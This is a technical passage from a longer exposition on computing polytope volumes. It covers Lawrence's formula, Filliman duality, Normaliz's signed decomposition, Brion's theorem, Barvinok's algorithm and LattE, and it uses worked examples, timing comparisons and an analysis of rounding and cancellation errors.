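At a vertex where more than d facets meet, there is no unique way to write c in terms of the normals. Lawrence uses the lexicographic perturbation described earlier to split such a vertex into several ordinary ones, each with its own basis. As the perturbation shrinks to zero, the γ_j and the determinants stay the same, because they depend only on the normals, and the value of f at each new vertex approaches its value at the original one. The volume changes continuously, so the formula remains true if we sum over the bases that are feasible in the perturbed polytope. The function f must also not be constant on any of the new edges.

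We can test this on the upside-down pyramid with top corners (±1,±1,0) and apex (0,0,−1), whose volume is 4/3. Take f(x) = x1 + 2x2 + 2x3. The four top corners are ordinary vertices, and their terms add up to 124/45. At the apex, f is −2, and the perturbation left the bases {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}, whose terms −8/15 and −8/9 add up to −64/45. The total is 60/45 = 4/3.

Four bases determine the apex, and adding up all four terms would count it twice. The two bases that the perturbation left out, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, have terms −4/45 and −4/3, which also add up to −64/45. Splitting the vertex amounts to triangulating the cone that the normals span, and Haase proved that every triangulation that comes from such a perturbation gives the vertex the same total contribution.

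Sometimes an easier fix is to choose f so that it is zero at the bad vertex. Kim shows that the two conditions, that the polytope be simple and that f not be constant on an edge, matter only away from the plane f(x) = 0. Vertices on the plane contribute nothing, however many facets meet there. In the pyramid example, adding 2 to f makes it zero at the apex. The terms for the four corners then become 25/12, 1/12, −1/12 and −3/4, which add up to 4/3. This works for one bad vertex, or a few that lie on a common plane, but not for a polytope that is degenerate everywhere.

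### Filliman's duality

Splitting a vertex by triangulating a cone of normals is part of a more general correspondence, which Filliman published in 1992. The correspondence turns an ordinary triangulation of one polytope into a signed decomposition of another.

If the origin lies inside P, we can scale each inequality to the form a_i·x ≤ 1. The polar polytope P° is then the convex hull of the vectors a_i. It has a vertex for each facet of P and a facet for each vertex of P. The polar of any simple polytope is simplicial. For example, the polar of a cube is a cross polytope.

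The next step is to triangulate P°. Each simplex in the triangulation has d+1 vertices w, and the d+1 hyperplanes w·x = 1 enclose another simplex, its dual. The dual gets a minus sign if an odd number of the original simplex's facets separate the original simplex from the origin, and a plus sign otherwise. By Filliman's theorem, the signed sum of the dual simplices is P. No facet of a simplex in the triangulation may lie in a hyperplane through the origin, because the dual of such a simplex is unbounded.

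The polar of the pentagon is another pentagon. If we cut it into three triangles from the vertex that corresponds to x1 ≥ 0, their duals are three triangles bounded by the original pentagon's lines. The first, with corners (0,0), (5,0) and (0,15/2), has area 75/4 and a plus sign. The other two have areas 49/12 and 2 and minus signs. The signed areas sum to 38/3. The two negative triangles are the corners that the double description method cut off when it built the pentagon.

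For the square with −1 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, the polar is a diamond with vertices (±1,0) and (0,±1). Cutting the diamond along a diagonal violates the condition, because the diagonal passes through the origin. The dual "triangle" would need two parallel sides. Instead, choose a point ω inside the diamond, such as (1/2,1/4), and join it to the four edges. The duals are four triangles, each with one corner at a vertex of the square and the opposite side on the line ω·x = 1, which is the line 2x1 + x2 = 4:

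| Vertex of the square | Other corners of the triangle | Signed area |
|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) | (5/2,−1), (−1,6) | 49/4 |
| (−1,1) | (3/2,1), (−1,6) | −25/4 |
| (1,−1) | (5/2,−1), (1,2) | −9/4 |
| (1,1) | (3/2,1), (1,2) | 1/4 |

The total is 4, the area of the square. The terms are the same as those in Lawrence's formula for f(x) = ω·x − 1, so joining a point ω to the boundary of the polar gives the same calculation as choosing f. As ω moves towards the origin, the line ω·x = 1 moves off to infinity and the triangles grow into the forward cones, as Kuperberg describes in *A generalization of Filliman duality*.

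Kuperberg also proves the theorem by reducing it to the case where a point on an edge splits one simplex into two. This case is enough because every relation between overlapping simplices follows from such splits. The two ends of the edge and the point between them lie on a line, so their three dual hyperplanes either share a common intersection of dimension d−2 or are parallel. The three dual simplices share all their other hyperplanes, and with the right signs they also form one simplex split into two. The proof doesn't require P to be convex. *Dual Mixed Volume* (Gao, Lam and Xue, 2024) extends the duality to unbounded regions.

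The duality explains why a cube is easy for Lawrence's formula. The cube's polar, the cross polytope, has 2^d facets, all simplices. Joining them to ω gives 2^d simplices, whose duals are the signed simplices that make up the cube. In dimension 20 there are 1,048,576 of these, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 simplices for Cohen and Hickey's method. By Hadamard's inequality, any triangulation of this cube has at least 33 billion simplices. Lawrence's formula can use far fewer because its signed simplices extend outside the cube.

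The cross polytope, by contrast, has an ordinary triangulation with only 2^(d−1) simplices. Its polar is the cube, and Cohen and Hickey's method cuts each of the cube's 2d facets into (d−1)! simplices, which makes 2d · (d−1)! = 2 · d! signed simplices in total. Kuperberg therefore recommends triangulating the polytope itself if it has few vertices and many facets, and its polar if it has many vertices and few facets.

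### How Normaliz uses the duality

Vinci applies Lawrence's formula at the vertices, as in the pentagon example. Bruns and Ichim mention that the program polymake has a version too, but only for smooth polytopes, which are simple polytopes whose edge directions at each vertex generate all the integer points. The polytopes from voting theory are not even simple. For these, Normaliz works through the polar polytope, in four steps that Bruns describes:

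1. Triangulate the polar polytope, whose vertices come directly from the inequalities.
2. Keep only the triangulation that this induces on the boundary.
3. Find a point ω inside the polar polytope such that joining ω to the boundary simplices satisfies Filliman's condition.
4. Compute the volumes of the dual simplices and add them up with their signs.

The second step needs no geometric computation. A facet of a simplex belongs to two simplices of the triangulation if it lies in the interior of the polar, and to only one if it lies on the boundary. The program can therefore list the facets of all the simplices and discard those that occur twice. This avoids a comparison with the facets of the polar, which correspond to the vertices of P and which Normaliz does not compute.

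In the third step, Normaliz has to check that none of the simplices with a corner at ω has a facet in a hyperplane through the origin. Such a hyperplane would contain both ω and the origin, so the program can instead join the boundary to the origin and check that ω lies on none of the resulting hyperplanes. This keeps the numbers much smaller, because ω usually has very large coordinates. Normaliz also tests two candidate points together. If none of these hyperplanes contains both points, a suitable combination of the two is a valid ω.

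Most of the arithmetic comes in the last step. Boundary simplices that belonged to the same simplex in step 1 differ in only one vertex, so the program can invert a matrix for the first and update that inverse for the others.

The times below are for 32 threads. "Condorcet" is the five-candidate polytope for elections in which some candidate beats all the others. In "Condorcet and second", another candidate also has to beat the remaining three.

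| Polytope | Dimension | Inequalities | Simplices in step 1 | Signed simplices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Borda | 23 | 33 | 100,738 | 324,862 | 1.7 s |
| 28-dimensional cube | 28 | 56 | 134 million | 268 million | 1 h 2 min |
| Birkhoff, n = 7 | 36 | 49 | 11 million | 85 million | 5 min 37 s |
| Birkhoff, n = 8 | 49 | 64 | 1.2 billion | 11 billion | 18 h |
| Condorcet | 119 | 124 | 137,105 | 6.6 million | 1 min 10 s |
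| Condorcet and second | 119 | 126 | 15.5 million | 609 million | 11 h 12 min |

For Strict Borda, the signed decomposition has about 325,000 simplices, while the ordinary triangulation underlying the descent algorithm has 20 billion. For the cube, signed decomposition took 127 GB of memory, compared with 428 GB for descent with merging. Memory use is still high because Normaliz has to store the triangulation of the polar, even though it never stores the vertices of the cube.

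The Condorcet polytope has 290,064 vertices, with an average of about 23 signed simplices each. A related polytope, for the event that the candidate with the most first-place votes also wins a runoff, has one more inequality. It has 81 million vertices and 94 million signed simplices, so it must be almost simple.

Every additional inequality makes the calculation much larger. The biggest polytope that Bruns and Ichim computed has 128 inequalities and 39 billion signed simplices, about 6,000 times as many simplices as the Condorcet polytope, which has 124 inequalities. The first three steps took 125 hours and 646 GB of memory, and a computing cluster then added up the volumes in about nine hours. Since their server had 1 TB of memory, they considered polytopes with more than 128 inequalities too large to compute.

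## Brion's theorem, Barvinok's decomposition and LattE

Lawrence's proof truncates an infinite cone with a half-space to give it a finite volume. Integrating a function that shrinks fast enough along the cone, such as an exponential, also gives a finite number. This second approach leads to the same volume formula, as well as to integrals of polynomials and a way to count integer points.

### Brion's theorem on an interval

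For any number s other than zero, the integral of e^(sx) over the interval [0,b] is

(e^(sb) − 1)/s.

The interval [0,b] has tangent cones [0,∞) at 0 and (−∞,b] at b. The integral of e^(sx) over [0,∞) is −1/s for negative s, and the integral over (−∞,b] is e^(sb)/s for positive s. These two expressions add up to the integral over [0,b], even though no value of s makes both integrals finite.

Gram's relation explains why. The interval [0,b] is [0,∞) plus (−∞,b] minus the whole line, so the sum is right if the integral over the line counts as zero. That integral is infinite for every s, but zero is the only finite value consistent with shifting. Shifting a region by 1 multiplies its integral by e^s but leaves the line unchanged, so the line's value I would have to satisfy I = e^s · I, which gives I = 0 when s ≠ 0.

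Brion's theorem (1988) extends this to every polytope. For a linear function ℓ·x, the integral of e^(ℓ·x) over the polytope is the sum of the corresponding expressions for the tangent cones at its vertices. The tangent cone of an edge or larger face contains a line, so its term in Gram's relation is zero by the shifting argument, and only the vertex terms remain.

The same theorem holds for sums over integer points. If b is an integer, the powers of x with exponents in the two tangent cones of [0,b] add up to 1/(1−x) and x^b/(1−x^(−1)), and

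1/(1−x) + x^b/(1−x^(−1)) = 1 + x + … + x^b.

Setting x = 1 on the right gives b + 1, the number of integer points in the interval. Both fractions on the left are undefined at x = 1, so a program that works with the fractions has to take a limit.

The argument assumes that we can assign values to infinite sums and integrals without contradiction. In *Theorems of Brion, Lawrence, and Varchenko on rational generating functions for cones*, Beck, Haase and Sottile call this a deep result for integer points and credit it to Khovanskii and Pukhlikov and to Lawrence. Brion's original proof used algebraic geometry, but Beck, Haase and Sottile give a short one based on counting.

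### The volume as a sum over tangent cones

Suppose that the tangent cone at v is simplicial, with edge directions u_1, …, u_d, and let U_v be the matrix with these columns. Every point of the cone has the form v + t_1 u_1 + … + t_d u_d with t_i ≥ 0. Using the t_i as coordinates brings in a factor |det U_v| and splits the integral into d one-dimensional ones, each equal to −1/(ℓ·u_i). The expression for the cone is therefore

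(−1)^d · |det U_v| · e^(ℓ·v) / ((ℓ·u_1) ⋯ (ℓ·u_d)).

The lengths of the edge directions don't matter, because doubling u_i doubles both the determinant and ℓ·u_i.

To get the volume, replace ℓ by tℓ and let t go to zero. The integral over the polytope approaches the integral of 1, which is the volume. Each vertex term now has t^d in its denominator, so we expand e^(tℓ·v) as the sum of (tℓ·v)^n/n! and keep the part that doesn't depend on t, which comes from n = d. This gives

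Vol(P) = (−1)^d/d! · Σ_v |det U_v| · (ℓ·v)^d / ((ℓ·u_1) ⋯ (ℓ·u_d)).

For the pentagon and ℓ = (1,1):

| Vertex | Edge directions | \|det U_v\| | ℓ·v | ℓ·u_1, ℓ·u_2 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0), (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| (5,0) | (−1,0), (−2,3) | 3 | 5 | −1, 1 | −75/2 |
| (7/3,4) | (2,−3), (−1,0) | 3 | 19/3 | −1, −1 | 361/6 |
| (2,4) | (1,0), (−1,−1) | 1 | 6 | 1, −2 | −9 |
| (0,2) | (1,1), (0,−1) | 1 | 2 | 2, −1 | −1 |

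These terms are the same as those in Lawrence's formula, and this holds for every simple polytope. To prove it, we scale each edge direction u_j so that a_j·u_j = −1, where a_j is the normal of the one binding inequality that stops binding along that edge. The other binding normals are perpendicular to u_j, so A_v U_v is minus the identity matrix and |det U_v| = 1/|det A_v|. Since c = γ_1 a_1 + … + γ_d a_d, taking ℓ = c gives ℓ·u_j = −γ_j. Substituting both into the formula turns each term into Lawrence's. For example, at (5,0) the scaled directions are (−2/3,1) and (−1/3,0), their determinant is 1/3, the products ℓ·u_j are 1/3 and −1/3, and the term is again −75/2.

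The two formulas use different cones. Tangent cones point into the polytope, whereas Lawrence's forward cones all open in the direction in which f grows. Haase converts one set of cones into the other by reversing edges one at a time. Each reversal changes the signed sum only by a cone that contains a line, and such cones count as zero.

The parts of the expansion with n < d have negative powers of t, so they must cancel. In other words,

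Σ_v |det U_v| · (ℓ·v)^n / ((ℓ·u_1) ⋯ (ℓ·u_d)) = 0 for n = 0, …, d−1.

On the pentagon, n = 0 gives 1 − 3 + 3 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and n = 1 gives 0 − 15 + 19 − 3 − 1 = 0. These identities are also why adding a constant to f doesn't change the value of Lawrence's formula.

If more than d edges meet at a vertex, we can cut its tangent cone into simplicial cones and add up their terms. In the upside-down pyramid, four edges meet at the apex (0,0,−1), in the directions (±1,±1,1). With ℓ = (1,2,2), cutting the cone along one diagonal plane gives the terms −16/15 and −16/45, and cutting it along the other gives 16/45 and −16/9. Both pairs add up to −64/45, the apex's contribution in the previous section, where we had to split the cone of normals instead.

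### Counting integer points needs smaller cones

The sum over integer points is harder to write down than the integral. Suppose that a simplicial cone has its vertex at the origin and that its generators u_1, …, u_d are integer vectors. Write x^m for x_1^(m_1) ⋯ x_d^(m_d). The sum of x^m over the integer points m in the cone is a fraction with denominator

(1 − x^(u_1)) ⋯ (1 − x^(u_d)).

Its numerator has one term for each integer point t_1 u_1 + … + t_d u_d with 0 ≤ t_i < 1. The number of these points is |det U|, which is called the index of the cone.

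A simplicial cone whose determinant has 20 digits therefore has a generating function with about 10^20 terms in its numerator. A unimodular cone has index 1, so its numerator has one term. Barvinok's 1994 algorithm decomposes any simplicial cone into a signed sum of unimodular cones.

The signs are what keep the number of cones small, as we can see from the cone with generators (1,0) and (1,k), whose index is k. Without signs, we have to cut it along the rays through (1,1), (1,2), …, (1,k−1), which gives k unimodular cones. Beck and colleagues note that this is the only way to do it. With signs, two cones are enough:

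cone of (1,0) and (0,1) minus cone of (0,1) and (1,k).

The first is the whole quadrant and the second is the part of it above the original cone. For k = 1,000,000, this replaces a million cones by two. (The subtraction also removes the points on the ray through (1,k), which we have to add back.)

### Barvinok's step

For a cone with index D greater than 1, the general step is:

1. Find a non-zero integer vector w = α_1 u_1 + … + α_d u_d in which every |α_i| is at most D^(−1/d). If no α_i is positive, replace w by −w.
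2. For each i with α_i ≠ 0, form a new cone by replacing u_i with w.
3. Give the new cone the sign of α_i. Up to boundaries, the signed sum of the new cones is the original cone.

A suitable w always exists. The points whose coefficients α_i satisfy the bound form a slanted box centred on the origin, with volume D · (2D^(−1/d))^d = 2^d. By Minkowski's theorem, such a box contains a non-zero integer point.

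Replacing u_i with w multiplies the determinant by α_i, so every new cone has index at most D^((d−1)/d). Repeating the step eventually reduces every index to 1. In the example above, w = (0,1) has coefficients −1/k and 1/k, and one step gives the two unimodular cones.

One step is not always enough. The cone with generators (1,0) and (2,5) has index 5, and w = (1,2) has coefficients 1/5 and 2/5. The new cones have indices 1 and 2, so the second needs another step.

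Each step divides a cone into at most d others and multiplies the logarithm of the index by at most (d−1)/d. For D = 10^12 in dimension 3, ten rounds always suffice, so there are at most 3^10 = 59,049 unimodular cones. In dimension 10, the same calculation gives 35 rounds and at most 10^35 cones. In general, the number of cones is at most roughly (log₂ D)^(d ln d). This is polynomial in the number of digits of D when d is fixed, but the exponent grows with d.

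The first step requires a short vector in a lattice, which programs usually find with the LLL algorithm. LLL isn't guaranteed to find the shortest vector, but Tao, Xin and Zhang (2025), in *Closed-Form Decomposition for Simplicial Cones and PDBarv Algorithm for Lattice Point Counting*, describe its results as good approximations.

Most of the later improvements concern the boundaries of the cones. Each integer point on a face that several cones share must be counted once in total, and tracking the shared faces takes a lot of work. One solution is to decompose the dual cone instead, which consists of all y with y·x ≥ 0 for every x in the original cone. Lower-dimensional cones on the dual side correspond to cones that contain a line, so the program can discard them.

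The disadvantage is that the dual cone can have a much larger index. For example, the cone with generators (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,k) has index k, but its dual has index k². Köppe (2006), in *A Primal Barvinok Algorithm Based on Irrational Decompositions*, decomposes the original cone and shifts the pieces slightly so that no integer point lies on a boundary. Köppe also stops decomposing before the index reaches 1, since a numerator with a few hundred terms is still manageable. The paper reports that the new variants were faster than existing ones by a large factor. Tao and colleagues decompose whichever of the cone and its dual has the smaller index, which made their program over 20% faster on average in dimension 5.

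None of this is necessary for the volume. The integral over a cone contains the determinant as a single factor, so a cone of index 10^20 takes one term, just like a unimodular one, and boundaries have volume zero. For the cone with generators (1,0) and (1,k), the integral of e^(ℓ·x) is

k / (ℓ_1(ℓ_1 + kℓ_2)).

Adding up the integrals of the k unimodular cones gives the same expression but takes k times as much work, so a volume program only has to cut the tangent cones into simplicial cones.

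### The volume as a leading coefficient

Counting integer points gives the volume indirectly. Let Q be a polytope whose vertices are integer points, and let nQ be Q enlarged by a factor of n. Ehrhart discovered that the number of integer points in nQ is a polynomial in n of degree d. *An Algorithmic Theory of Lattice Points in Polyhedra* (Barvinok and Pommersheim, 1999) states that the polynomial's leading coefficient is the volume of Q and its constant term is 1. For the cube with corners (±1,±1,±1), the polynomial is (2n+1)³ = 8n³ + 12n² + 6n + 1, so the volume is 8.

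The pentagon has a vertex at (7/3,4), so we enlarge it by a factor of 3 first. The result, Q, has 131 integer points, 99 of them in its interior. Ehrhart's polynomial p satisfies p(0) = 1 and p(1) = 131. A reciprocity law also gives p(−1) = 99, since at negative integers the polynomial counts interior points, up to a sign that is positive in even dimensions. The only quadratic with these values is

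p(n) = 114n² + 16n + 1.

The area of Q is therefore 114, and the area of the pentagon is 114/9 = 38/3.

Without interpolation, point counts converge slowly to the area. The enlarged polygon 100Q has 1,141,601 integer points, and dividing by 100² gives 114.1601, which is still off by 0.16. Interpolation gives the exact value, but in dimension d it needs enough counts to determine a polynomial of degree d. Each count requires either a search through all the points or Barvinok's decomposition of every tangent cone, whereas the volume formula needs only one sum over simplicial cones.

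De Loera, Dutra and colleagues (2013), in *Software for exact integration of polynomials over polyhedra*, used this shortcut to calculate how often a runoff between the top two candidates would change the winner of a three-candidate plurality election. Earlier researchers had calculated this probability by computing Ehrhart polynomials with periodic coefficients. Only the leading coefficients matter for a large electorate, so De Loera and colleagues computed a single volume, 71/414,720, which gives a probability of 71/576, or 12.33%.

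The earlier researchers had considered the four-candidate case too large for their method. De Loera and colleagues' program, LattE integrale, computed the 23-dimensional volume in about a minute, giving a probability of 12.27%. With five candidates, they gave up after lrs had listed 12.5 million vertices. Normaliz later handled a closely related five-candidate polytope using signed decomposition.

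### LattE integrale

LattE began in 2001 as a program for counting integer points and was the first implementation of Barvinok's algorithm. LattE integrale, the version that added volumes and integrals, has two modes:

- The triangulation mode cuts the whole polytope into simplices and adds up their volumes.
- The cone-decomposition mode cuts each tangent cone into simplicial cones and applies the volume formula above.

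In cone mode, the program chooses ℓ at random and starts again with another ℓ if ℓ·u_i is zero for some edge. According to *A User's Guide for LattE integrale v1.7.2* (Baldoni, Berline and colleagues, 2014), the program runs both modes unless the user selects one, so the user can compare two calculations. These share some steps, such as reading the input, so agreement does not rule out every mistake. LattE calculates with exact integers and fractions and does not accept floating-point input. Its integration routines, unlike its counting routines, require a full-dimensional polytope.

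### Integrating a polynomial density

A volume gives a probability only if all points are equally likely. If some points are more likely than others, and a polynomial describes their density, we need the integral of that polynomial over the polytope. The expansion in powers of t already contains such integrals. Comparing the coefficients of t^M instead of the constant terms gives

∫_P (ℓ·x)^M dx = (−1)^d · M!/(M+d)! · Σ_v |det U_v| · (ℓ·v)^(M+d) / ((ℓ·u_1) ⋯ (ℓ·u_d)).

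The volume is the case M = 0.

Suppose that a random point in the rectangle 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 5, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4 has density proportional to x1 + x2. For the pentagon, taking ℓ = (1,1) and M = 1 gives

(0 − 375 + 6859/9 − 108 − 4)/6 = 1238/27.

The integral over the rectangle is 90, so the point lands in the pentagon with probability 619/1215, or about 51%. Under a uniform distribution, the probability would be 19/30, or about 63%. It is lower here because the density is highest near the corner (5,4), which is outside the pentagon.

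To integrate other polynomials, LattE first writes them as sums of powers of linear functions. For example,

x1·x2 = ½(x1 + x2)² − ½x1² − ½x2².

A similar identity exists for every monomial, but the number of powers grows quickly. In De Loera and colleagues' tests, a random monomial of degree 10 in three variables needed 66 powers on average, and one of degree 50 in ten variables needed 31 million.

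This decomposition also fixes ℓ, so the program can no longer choose a different ℓ when ℓ·u_i is zero. For example, to integrate x1 over the unit square, it must use ℓ = (1,0), and ℓ·u_i is zero for the vertical edges. LattE replaces ℓ by (1+ε, ε) and keeps only the part of each vertex's term that does not depend on ε. The 1/ε parts at (1,0) and (1,1) cancel. These two vertices contribute −1/3 and 5/6, and the other two contribute nothing, so the integral is 1/2.

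LattE integrates a power of a linear function quickly, taking 1.25 seconds on average for a 1,000th power over a simplex in dimension 400. Most of the difficulty comes from the number of such powers needed to write a polynomial as a sum of them. A monomial of degree 50 over a simplex in dimension 8 took 141 seconds on average. *How to Integrate a Polynomial over a Simplex* (2008) proves that a power of one linear function, or any polynomial of fixed degree, can be integrated over a simplex in polynomial time. Powers of quadratic functions cannot, unless P = NP.

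Exact integration can be faster than numerical integration, so it can be useful even when an approximation is enough. For products of ten linear factors over simplices in dimension 4, LattE took 0.42 seconds on average and the numerical library CUBPACK took 54 seconds. CUBPACK's times also varied widely between simplices.

### When each mode wins

The two modes differ mainly in the number of pieces they use. As with Lawrence's formula, a simple polytope needs only one cone per vertex. The 8-dimensional cube therefore needs 256 cones, compared with 40,320 simplices in Cohen and Hickey's method. The 8-dimensional cross polytope has a triangulation with only 128 simplices, but each of its 16 tangent cones splits into 64 simplicial cones, for a total of 1,024.

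Cone decomposition needs at most d+1 times as many pieces as triangulation. In any triangulation, the simplices that meet at a vertex also divide its tangent cone into simplicial cones, and each simplex has d+1 vertices. The number of simplices has no similar bound in terms of the number of cones, as the cube shows.

De Loera and colleagues timed both modes on random polytopes in dimensions 5 to 7. Triangulation was generally faster for simplicial polytopes and cone decomposition for simple ones. In dimensions 3 and 4, the times were too close to show a trend. They also tested a collection of special polytopes and their polars, with these results in seconds:

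| Polytope | Dimension | Vertices | Triangulation | Cone decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM_8-16 (a cross polytope) | 8 | 16 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| its polar (a cube, up to a linear map) | 8 | 256 | – | 0.15 |
| CUT5 | 10 | 16 | 0.94 | 2.72 |
| its polar | 10 | 56 | 2,047 | 38 |
| HC_7-64 | 7 | 64 | 76 | 13 |
| its polar | 7 | 78 | 762 | 62 |
| Birkhoff, n = 5 | 16 | 120 | – | – |
| its polar | 16 | 25 | 489 | – |

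A dash means that no time is available for that run, presumably because it did not finish. When both modes finished, triangulation was about three times as fast in the cases it won. Cone decomposition was up to 53 times as fast in the cases it won, not counting the cube. This fits the limit on the number of cones and makes cone decomposition the safer first choice for a polytope of unknown type. Neither mode produced a volume for the Birkhoff polytope with n = 5, an easy case for Normaliz, which suggests a problem with the program itself.

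The same study compared LattE's cone mode with HOT, the hybrid method in Vinci. The times include finding the vertices from the inequalities.

| Polytope | Vertices | Vinci (HOT) | LattE (cones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-dimensional cube | 16,384 | 150 s | 7.9 s |
| rv-10-14 | 14 | 1,061 s | 95 s |
| rh-10-25 | 7,724 | 18 s | 4,000 s |

On the cube, LattE was faster because of its method. Its sum over the cones took 1.3 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for HOT. On rv-10-14, Vinci spent nearly all its time finding the vertices with cdd. LattE used a different conversion program, 4ti2, so the result reflects the choice of program.

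On rh-10-25, LattE spent almost all its time adding up the terms for the cones, taking about half a second per vertex, compared with less than a ten-thousandth of a second per vertex on the cube. The difference is probably due to the size of the numbers. LattE first enlarges a polytope until all its vertices are integer points, and the enlargement factor can be enormous when there are thousands of vertices whose coordinates have different denominators.

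Vinci avoids this overhead by using floating-point arithmetic, but its answers were sometimes wrong. De Loera and colleagues tested HOT on cyclic polytopes, whose vertices have the form (t, t², …, t^d) and therefore mix small and very large coordinates. Up to dimension 5, HOT's volumes were nearly correct. In dimension 6, the errors reached 12.5%, and in dimension 7, HOT returned a volume of zero for four of the five polytopes.

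## Rounding, cancellation and checks on the answer

Vinci and Qhull calculate in double precision, the usual floating-point format, which keeps about 16 significant digits. That would be more than enough for almost any use of a volume if the digits were still correct at the end, but HOT returned a volume of zero for some cyclic polytopes, a result with no correct digits.

### How a signed sum loses digits

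Lawrence's formula, with its one signed term per vertex, works for any function f(x) = c·x + q that is not constant on an edge. The pentagon's right-hand edge lies on the line 3x1 + 2x2 = 15, so c = (3,2) does not work. The vector c = (3, 2+ε) works for every small positive ε, but f then changes by only 4ε along that edge. With q = 0, the terms are:

| Vertex | f(v) | \|det A_v\| | γ_1, γ_2 | Term |
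|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | −3, −(2+ε) | 0 |
| (5,0) | 15 | 3 | −ε, 1 | −37.5/ε |
| (7/3,4) | 15 + 4ε | 3 | ε, 1 | 37.5/ε + 20 + 8ε/3 |
| (2,4) | 14 + 4ε | 1 | −3, 5+ε | about −6.53 |
| (0,2) | 4 + 2ε | 1 | −(5+ε), 2+ε | about −0.80 |

On paper, the two large terms leave 20 + 8ε/3, and the total is 38/3 for every ε. A floating-point program has to find that 20 by subtracting two huge numbers that agree in most of their digits. How well it can do so depends on the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size:

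| ε | Size of the two large terms | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 4 × 10^5 | 0.00000000006 |
| 10^−7 | 4 × 10^8 | 0.00000006 |
| 10^−10 | 4 × 10^11 | 0.00006 |
| 10^−13 | 4 × 10^14 | 0.06 |
| 10^−15 | 4 × 10^16 | 8 |

For ε = 10^−10, storing a large term can shift it by 0.00003, and rounding in f(v) and its square adds somewhat more error. As a result, the computed area is off by around 0.0001, which leaves four or five correct digits. For ε = 10^−15, the large terms can differ by 16 or 24 but not by 20. For ε = 10^−16, the program rounds 2 + ε to 2 and divides by zero, an error that is easy to notice.

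Each term is correct to about 15 digits. The subtraction removes the leading digits, which the two terms share, and leaves the ones that rounding has spoiled. Numerical analysts call this cancellation. They measure it with a condition number, which for a sum is

(sum of the absolute values of the terms) / (absolute value of the sum).

The base-10 logarithm of the condition number is roughly the number of digits lost. With c = (1,1), the pentagon's condition number is 8.5, so the computation loses about one digit. With c = (3, 2 + 10^−10), it is 6 × 10^10, and the computation loses nearly 11. The triangulation's sum, 10 + 2/3 + 2, has condition number 1, like every sum of positive terms.

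### How bad it gets in higher dimensions

The terms contain f(v)^d, so they grow quickly if f is large on the whole polytope. With c = (1,1), moving the pentagon by 1,000 in both coordinates raises the condition number from 8.5 to 1.3 million. For the original pentagon, choosing q = −3 makes f take both signs and lowers the condition number to 2.3. In dimension 20, a polytope whose distance from the origin is ten times its size can have terms around 10^20 times as large as they need to be, unless q is chosen sensibly.

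It is harder to avoid edges on which f is nearly constant. A simple polytope with n vertices has nd/2 edges, so rh-10-25, with 7,724 vertices in dimension 10, has 38,620. If their directions are spread evenly, then for a random c, f will change along one of them at only about 10^−5 of the maximum possible rate.

Büeler, Enge and Fukuda found that the condition number of Lawrence's formula reached 10¹⁴ on their test polytopes, which leaves about two correct digits in double precision. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* (2018) applies the formula to simplices cut by parallel hyperplanes, which describe portfolios of stocks. Above dimension 30, double precision became so unstable that rational arithmetic was necessary. The paper also describes Lawrence's own choice of the vector c = (1, M, M², …) as having very little practical importance.

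Cancellation is far worse for the election polytopes. According to Bruns, the simplex volumes in the signed sum easily reach 10^100, while the total may be around 10^−6. For the 23-dimensional polytope "4 rules", Vinci's HOT method gives the correct volume, 1.2605 × 10^−25, but its version of Lawrence's formula gives 9.287 × 10^−8.

The second number is too large by a factor of more than 10^17. It is impossible because it exceeds the volume of the simplex of all election results, which contains the polytope. The simplex has volume 1/23!, about 4 × 10^−23, if one variable is eliminated, and √24/23!, about 2 × 10^−22, otherwise. Comparing the answer with either value would have exposed the error.

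For some shapes there is a formula without cancellation. *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* uses one for a simplex cut by a single inequality. Take the triangle (0,0), (5,0), (0,15/2) and the inequality x2 ≤ 4. At the vertices, x2 − 4 is −4, −4 and 7/2. With one positive value Y, the recursion starts with a = 0 and, for each negative value X, replaces a by

(Y·a + |X|) / (Y + |X|).

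Here a becomes 8/15 and then 176/225, the fraction of the triangle that remains. Every step is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so no large terms arise. The general version handles several positive values. It also uses only weighted averages and needs on the order of d² operations. A different exact formula for the same volume, based on partial fractions, showed discrepancies in double precision above dimension 20.

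### Positive terms can be wrong too

Adding up the simplex volumes in a triangulation loses little accuracy to rounding, because the volumes are all positive. A sum of a billion positive numbers in double precision keeps at least six correct digits, even if every rounding error goes in the same direction. The result still depends on accurate simplex volumes and a correct list of simplices.

A determinant is also a signed sum. The points (t, t²) for t = 1000, 1001 and 1002 form a triangle with difference vectors (1,2001) and (2,4004). Its determinant is 4004 − 4002 = 2, so the subtraction loses more than three significant digits. Cyclic polytopes have vertices of this kind, which is probably why HOT still failed on them although it has no negative terms.

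The list of simplices depends on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a point lies above a hyperplane. A rounding error of 10^−16 can reverse such a decision, and the resulting error in the volume can be any size.

The 1997 timings that Enge reprints include six wrong volumes. The perturbed version of Lawrence's formula produced two, for Fm-6 and the 9-dimensional cross polytope. The other four, all for polytopes with random facets, came from the Delaunay triangulation, which Vinci computed by calling Qhull.

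Random facets produce vertices that are difficult to handle numerically. The polytope rh-8-20 has 1,115 vertices, each on eight of its 20 facets, so an average facet contains 446 of them. Those 446 points should lie in one hyperplane, but after rounding they only almost do. A program given only the vertices therefore needs a way to determine which points belong to the same facet. Vinci also ran Qhull with the option Q0, which turns off the facet merging that Qhull normally uses to handle such inputs, so the wrong volumes are not due to Qhull alone.

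Degenerate input caused trouble even in two dimensions. In Enge's test of the square with area 4, Qhull warned of precision problems. The volume in the printed log is 4.000000000000e+02, or 400, which may be a misprint because Enge treats the test as passed. Vinci's developers considered the Delaunay option too unstable and removed it before releasing the program.

When Enge repeated the study in 2020, the same four volumes were wrong. The perturbed Lawrence formula now failed on all 15 polytopes tested, including cubes, although it had been right on all of them in 1997. Enge suspects a mismatch with a newer version of lrs, so some of the wrong volumes may not be due to rounding. The runs also used different vectors c, because Vinci starts its random number generator from a fixed seed to make runs repeatable, but the same seed gives different numbers on different machines.

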